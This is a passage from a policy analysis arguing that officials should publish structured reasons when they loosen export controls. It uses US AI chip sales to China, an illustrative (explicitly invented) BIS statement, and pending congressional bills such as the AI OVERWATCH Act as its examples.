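In the cases so far, some officials explained their decisions at length and others hardly at all. Only a few changed their decisions afterwards.

| Case | Form of loosening | Reasons published? | Who could check them | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags, 1981 | Repeal | Yes, with a gap | Courts | The department brought back a passive-restraint rule |
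| Gun files, 2018 | Letter and temporary change | Briefly | Courts | A judge cancelled both |
| Gun files, 2020 | Final rule | More fully | No court, as judges later held | After public comments, Commerce added a control on files posted online |
| F-35 parts, 2024 | Exception | In outline | Judges who read the secret evidence; Parliament | The exports continued |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Non-enforcement | A few sentences in a press release | GAO, which could only advise | GAO called the policy a rule; BIS did not resume enforcement |
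| Affiliates Rule, 2025 | Suspension | No | Congress | Senators proposed cancelling the suspension, apparently without a vote |
| British planning bill, 2025 | New law | Only a claim that protection would not fall | The environmental watchdog; Parliament | Ministers amended the bill |
| H200 rule, 2026 | Looser licensing policy | A few sentences, without evidence | Congress | Nothing visible |
| H200 sales, 2026 | Licences | No | Congressional committees, in confidence | A House committee published the records months later |
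| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Private letter | Barely | Nobody outside government | Nothing visible |
| EU high-risk AI rules, 2026 | Postponement | In detail | Parliament and Council; courts in theory | Legislators kept a registration duty but accepted the delay |

Officials made concessions mostly when someone else could block their plans. Judges stopped the airbag repeal and the first release of the gun files. British ministers needed the House of Lords to pass their bill, and the European Commission needed votes in the Parliament and the Council. Even Commerce's extra control on gun files came when officials had reason to fear another defeat in court. BIS continued to set aside the AI Diffusion Rule, and GAO could not stop it.

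But these cases also differ in law and politics. All five recent American decisions came from one department, under one administration and one statute. Their brevity might be a habit of that administration and have little to do with the lack of court review. BIS had explained the AI Diffusion Rule at length, even though no court could review that either. The British government had promised voters it would restore nature, while the Trump administration had promised to deregulate.

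The cases are also a skewed sample, because successes that cause no dispute leave no record. Nobody knows how many loosenings officials dropped because they couldn't write a decent explanation. Even the two gun-file decisions aren't a clean comparison. The cases therefore support giving someone the power to delay an unexplained decision more strongly than they support publication alone, but they can't show how much either would achieve.

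### Which decisions to cover

If the duty applies only to published rules, officials can avoid it by announcing a change in a press release or a letter. A duty based on effect could instead cover any decision that lets people do something a control had prevented, or lets them expect no penalty for doing it. The second part would cover BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

The officials making the decision would have to apply the definition, because only they can do so before the decision takes effect. GAO could then check their answer. It spent almost six months on the AI Diffusion Rule, so it would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days. It would also need a right to the relevant documents.

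A threshold would keep out trivial cases. Changes that apply to everyone could always need a statement, while a licence would need one only above a certain amount of computing power. Officials should add up each buyer's purchases over a year, including those of its subsidiaries, or companies will split their orders. (Contractors seem to have arranged their affairs around the $20 million threshold in Stiglitz's study.)

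The number of statements might be small. BIS approved chip sales to China across 21 applications, which averaged about 42,000 chips each. Explaining each approval would have required 21 statements in under four months.

### What the explanation should contain

An instruction to "give reasons" invites a paragraph about the national interest. Chen and Libgober's experiments also suggest that writing a few sentences of free-form reasons does little about partisan bias. Specific questions should work better:

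- What did the government previously find about the danger, and does it still believe this?
- What has changed since then?
- What other options did officials consider, including a smaller relaxation, and why did they reject them?
- How much harm do they expect, and to whom?
- Has anyone paid or promised the government anything in return?
- When will officials look at the decision again, and what would make them restore the control?

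The airbag repeal failed on the question about alternatives. The question about payment is less common, but to answer it the government would have had to disclose the 25% charge on H200 sales and say whether Anthropic's offer of computing power was a condition of releasing its models.

### When to publish, and for whom

Ideally, officials would write their reasons before committing to a decision, but no statute can stop a president from announcing a chip sale on social media first. Congress could still bar BIS from issuing the licence until 30 days after it publishes the reasons.

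When a government must publish its reasons should depend on whether officials can undo the decision. For exported chips and published model weights, the statement should come before the controls are loosened. For a model like Fable, which its developer can switch off again, a statement on the day of release would be enough.

The public should get the statement, and the congressional committees should get whatever officials have to keep secret. If officials withhold something, they should say so and explain what harm disclosure would do. An inspector general could check whether the public part is misleading without the rest.

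### What happens if officials don't comply

Congress could let courts enforce the duty, but it would have to amend ECRA's exemption from the APA, and someone with standing would have to sue. Congress could limit judges to checking whether officials had published an answer to every question, but if Shapiro is right, judges would eventually review the quality of the answers too.

Delaying a decision's legal effect until the reasons are published would enforce the duty without a lawsuit. If a licence is void until BIS publishes its statement, the exporter has a strong motive to make sure BIS publishes it, because no company wants to ship a billion dollars' worth of chips under a void licence. Congress could also provide that a company may not rely on an announced policy of non-enforcement unless officials have explained it. Exporters usually gain from a loosening and have no reason to question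 it, but these rules would lead them to demand an explanation. However, they would only need the explanation to be published and wouldn't care whether it was honest.

A legislative vote is more democratic but rarely succeeds, since the president can veto the result. A watchdog can judge quality, as the Office for Environmental Protection did with the British planning bill, but it can't stop anything. An expiry date makes officials revisit a decision but not explain it, as BIS showed when it extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

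For export controls, delayed effect combined with a watchdog looks most promising, because both would work without the courts.

### A worked example: the January 2026 chip rule

In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, gives several facts that BIS left out of its rule. He calculates that the volume cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. He also reports David Sacks's argument for the sales, that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build up its own chipmakers.

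The following statement is invented. It uses public facts, but the judgments are only guesses at what officials might have written.

1. We will consider licences case by case for AI chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Until now we have normally refused to license these chips for China.
2. In January 2025 we found that advanced AI models could help foreign militaries, hackers and people trying to make weapons of mass destruction. We still think so.
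3. We have changed our minds about what refusal achieves. We now believe it helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to grow, and that this will harm the United States more than the sales will.
4. We considered refusing all sales, and allowing only weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20. The Chinese government has told companies not to buy the H20, so we doubt that allowing it alone would slow Huawei down.
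5. Under the volume cap, Chinese companies could buy about 900,000 chips, roughly twice China's expected production this year. Some of this computing power may reach the military despite our conditions.
6. The government will collect 25% of the value of the sales. We would have made the same decision without this money.
7. We have sent our assessments of individual buyers to two congressional committees and withheld them here, because they would reveal intelligence sources.
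8. By January 2027 we will publish how many chips we have licensed and whether Chinese companies are buying fewer of Huawei's. If they are not, we will go back to refusing licences unless we publish a new statement.

This fits on a page, and a critic could challenge it immediately. Points 3 and 5 are in tension. If Chinese companies bought the American chips in addition to all the chips their own factories made, the year's new supply would roughly triple. If they bought only American chips, it would still double. Officials would therefore have to argue that weakening Huawei is worth a large increase in China's computing power, which is a reasonable position.

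Point 6 would be the easiest to lie about. An inspector general could check the statement against internal emails, and a false one would at least be on record.

The statement probably wouldn't have stopped the sales, since the president had already announced them. But officials might have chosen a lower cap if someone had been required to write down what it allowed. By 11 May, BIS had approved almost as many chips as Khawam had calculated the whole cap would allow.

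### What Congress is considering

Congress already has a model in the Arms Export Control Act. Since 1976, as Khawam explains, the executive branch has had to notify Congress before approving a major arms sale, normally 30 days ahead, or 15 for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, and none has blocked a sale.

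The more useful scrutiny happens 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, when the State Department usually shows committees a proposed sale in confidence. Staff ask for briefings and question who will use the weapons. If a committee's chair or ranking member objects, the department generally waits, but it does so voluntarily. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee's hold, and Congress had no remedy except another resolution.

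House Republicans wanted similar oversight of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Brian Mast introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025). Under this text, BIS would have to send two committees each proposed licence for advanced chips going to China or certain other countries, at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to:

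- certify that it can verify and enforce safeguards against the buyer helping the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, and explain how the licence conditions achieve this,
- certify that the sale won't leave Americans short of chips or reduce the American lead in computing power, and
- hand over the analyses behind these certifications, with an assessment of how the sale affects American leadership in AI.

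These count as reasons, and they are much fuller than the arms-sale notice that inspired the bill. In April, senators from both parties introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It adds a certification that the sale won't harm national security and lengthens the wait to 60 days around the summer recess, but drops the special procedure for a vote to block a sale. It also bans sales of the most powerful chips outright.

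Both texts call for a strategy that would answer whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, a question BIS avoided in January.

The certifications may be too strict to encourage honesty. Any chip sold to China adds to China's computing power, so an official who reads the words literally could almost never certify that a sale won't reduce the American lead. The Senate text also requires officials to state that the government has "no information" that the buyer supports the military, even indirectly. An official who thinks a sale is worth some risk can't say so in the certification. She can refuse the licence or interpret the wording loosely, which gives her a motive to understate the risk, much as British ministers have a motive to deny that a bill lowers environmental protection. Congress can pass a ban if it wants one, but officials who must explain a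 loosening should be able to admit its drawbacks.

Senator Jim Banks, the bill's Republican sponsor, announced in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include a version of it. His summary in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) lists certifications about American supply, factory capacity, existing restrictions on users and remote access, but doesn't mention the underlying analyses. The conditions of BIS's January rule already cover most of the subjects to be certified, and Banks presented the bill as putting Trump's own policy into law.

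Moloney wants the committee of officials that manages the Entity List to give "specific and articulable facts" when it adds, changes or removes a listing, cite the part of ECRA it relies on, and report each year to Congress and the public. She notes that officials often don't publish their reasons for removals. When they removed the Chinese company Hefei Bitland in 2024, after four years on the list, they said only that they had relied on information BIS had received and on the committee's review. Moloney mainly wants to protect BIS from hostile courts and make sure listed companies are treated fairly, but under her proposal everyone else would also learn why a restriction had ended.

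| Proposal or law | Reasons or notice? | Who receives it | What can stop the decision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House text | Reasons, with analyses | Two committees | A 30-day wait and a joint resolution | A later draft passed committee 42 to 2 in January |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate text | Reasons, with analyses | Two committees | A wait of 30 or 60 days | Introduced in April |
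| Version for the defence bill | Certifications, by Banks's account | Congress | A 30-day window to block licences | Leaders have agreed to include it |
| Arms Export Control Act | Mainly notice | Congress | A joint resolution | In force |
| Moloney's proposal | Reasons | Listed companies, Congress and the public | Nothing new | Academic proposal |

The defence bill is the most likely route into law. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to get enough votes to begin debating its own. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports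 that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the combined bill, which they expected to release within days. The bill would also include two other measures, on tracking exported chips and on chipmaking equipment.

Congress could still drop the measures. Last year the Senate passed a related bill, the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators dropped it from the defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. This year Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress not to harm the AI chip industry. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China also objects, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains.

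Even if Congress passed the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced, the public would see little of BIS's reasoning, because BIS would send it only to the two committees. The Act also deals with chip licences for a few countries, so it wouldn't have required BIS to explain why it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule or suspended the Affiliates Rule, or Commerce to explain its letters to Anthropic.

### Why not require reasons for tightening too?

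A duty that covers only loosening assumes that the existing control deserves protection, which is often untrue. The AI Diffusion Rule was rushed out and limited chip sales even to friendly countries. Commerce's first letter to Anthropic cut off partners who were using Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in software, so a control meant to reduce cyberattacks could have made some of them easier.

The evidence about giving reasons also doesn't support different rules for tightening and loosening controls. If having to answer specific questions makes officials think, it should do so whether they are imposing a restriction or lifting one. The Supreme Court applied the same test to both in the airbag case.

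A duty that applied to all changes would also remove the need to decide which ones are loosenings. BIS's rule of November 2026 repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but imposed new limits on data centres, so lawyers could disagree about whether it loosened controls overall. If BIS had to explain every significant change, it would explain each part of the rule.

Each new administration could reverse a duty that applies only to loosening controls. A government that dislikes regulation can instead make agencies justify keeping rules, as the White House did in 2025 for rules that agencies had flagged as possibly unlawful. Both parties have more reason to keep a duty that covers both loosening and tightening, because it also restrains their opponents.

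Supporters of a one-sided duty can answer that the current system is already lopsided. As Moloney points out, ECRA entitles applicants to know why BIS refused them a licence. Nobody has a matching right to know why BIS approved one, and people endangered by looser controls are less able to lobby than companies hurt by tighter ones. Judge Whaley's dissent in the gun-files case also supports their position.

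That is a good argument for requiring reasons when officials loosen a control, but it doesn't show that they should be free to tighten one without giving reasons. The stronger argument for treating the two differently is that some loosenings can't be reversed. Officials can't get chips back after wrongly allowing a sale, but if they wrongly block one, they can approve it a month later, though the company may lose money and customers in the meantime.

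The better design would probably require officials to answer the same questions about every significant change, but with different deadlines. They would publish their answers before making a change that they can't undo. In an emergency they could restrict something at once and explain within, say, two weeks. Under that rule Commerce could still have sent its letter to Anthropic on 12 June, but it would have had to explain it publicly by 26 June, when it began to release the models. Most decisions that needed advance reasons would be loosenings, but nobody would have to presume that loosening is wrong.

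### Hasty rules, delay and stock phrases

A new government may inherit a rule that its predecessor rushed out, and a duty to explain the repeal would give that rule an unearned advantage. This drawback is real, but much smaller than that of a ban on weakening rules. If the old findings were thin, officials could say so in their explanation. They could also be allowed to postpone a rule once, for up to six months, with a short statement that they are reviewing it. To keep hasty rules from becoming entrenched, controls issued without public comment could expire unless officials justify them within a year.

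Opponents will also say that explanations cause delay. The research on American rulemaking supports this less than they might expect, and a page of answers takes far less work than the procedure studied. The 30-day wait is a more serious concern because a month is a long time in AI. Anthropic's models, for example, came off the market and returned within three weeks. The delay is another reason to require the wait only for decisions that officials can't reverse.

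Boilerplate is harder to prevent, even with specific questions. A watchdog could test for it by asking whether the same words would justify the opposite decision equally well. BIS's phrase about ensuring "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI would fail this test. Numbers and dates are harder to fake because people can later compare them with what happened. Some officials will still write empty explanations, but the public will at least know that they had no better reasons or chose not to share them.

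### Adversaries and the president's authority

Publishing part of a reason and giving the rest to committees would protect most intelligence, but it would do less to protect a bargaining position. Khawam describes how Washington and Beijing both use chip approvals as leverage, with Beijing telling companies to pause orders that Washington had permitted. If BIS announced that it would stop sales unless Huawei lost customers, Chinese officials would know what to arrange or conceal. American negotiators can fairly argue for keeping such a test and its date secret for a time. They can hardly argue the same for the estimate of how many chips a rule allows, since any analyst can work that out.

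Some object that Congress would be intruding on the president's power over foreign affairs. When someone on social media called the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct". Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and that presidents control exports because Congress has delegated that power to them by statute. Congress has also taken such decisions back, as it did in a defence bill for 1999 that moved commercial satellites to the stricter arms-export system after worries about technology reaching China.

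No court has struck down the arms-sale procedure in 50 years, and a duty to explain is milder than a law that lets Congress block a sale. Congress would have a weaker claim to the contents of a president's conversations with Xi Jinping, but it could avoid that dispute by asking what effect the government expects a licence to have, without asking who said what in the negotiations.

Khawam's practical doubt is more troubling than the constitutional one. The arms-sale system works largely because both branches have found it convenient to cooperate. An administration that opposes the new law could send Congress only the required minimum, on the last permitted day. It therefore matters that an unexplained licence should have no legal effect, because that rule doesn't depend on goodwill.

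### Decisions that nobody writes down

If written decisions need reasons, officials have an incentive to stop putting decisions in writing. They can tell staff in a meeting to leave certain companies alone, or send fewer inspectors, or let an investigation lapse, which would leave GAO no document to examine.

Officials would find it harder to avoid the duty by loosening controls informally when the change is large. An exporter needs a written licence, and a company planning to spend billions wants more than a rumour that officials won't enforce a rule. If the law lets companies rely only on relaxations that officials have explained, informal assurances are much less useful to them. A later administration could also bring a case against a company for breaking a rule that its predecessor had quietly agreed not to enforce.

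The duty would mostly not cover lax enforcement. BIS could be required to publish regular totals of its inspections, investigations and penalties, so that outsiders would notice a sudden drop and ask about it. But they couldn't tell from the figures whether officials had decided to be lenient with smugglers or had lost staff.
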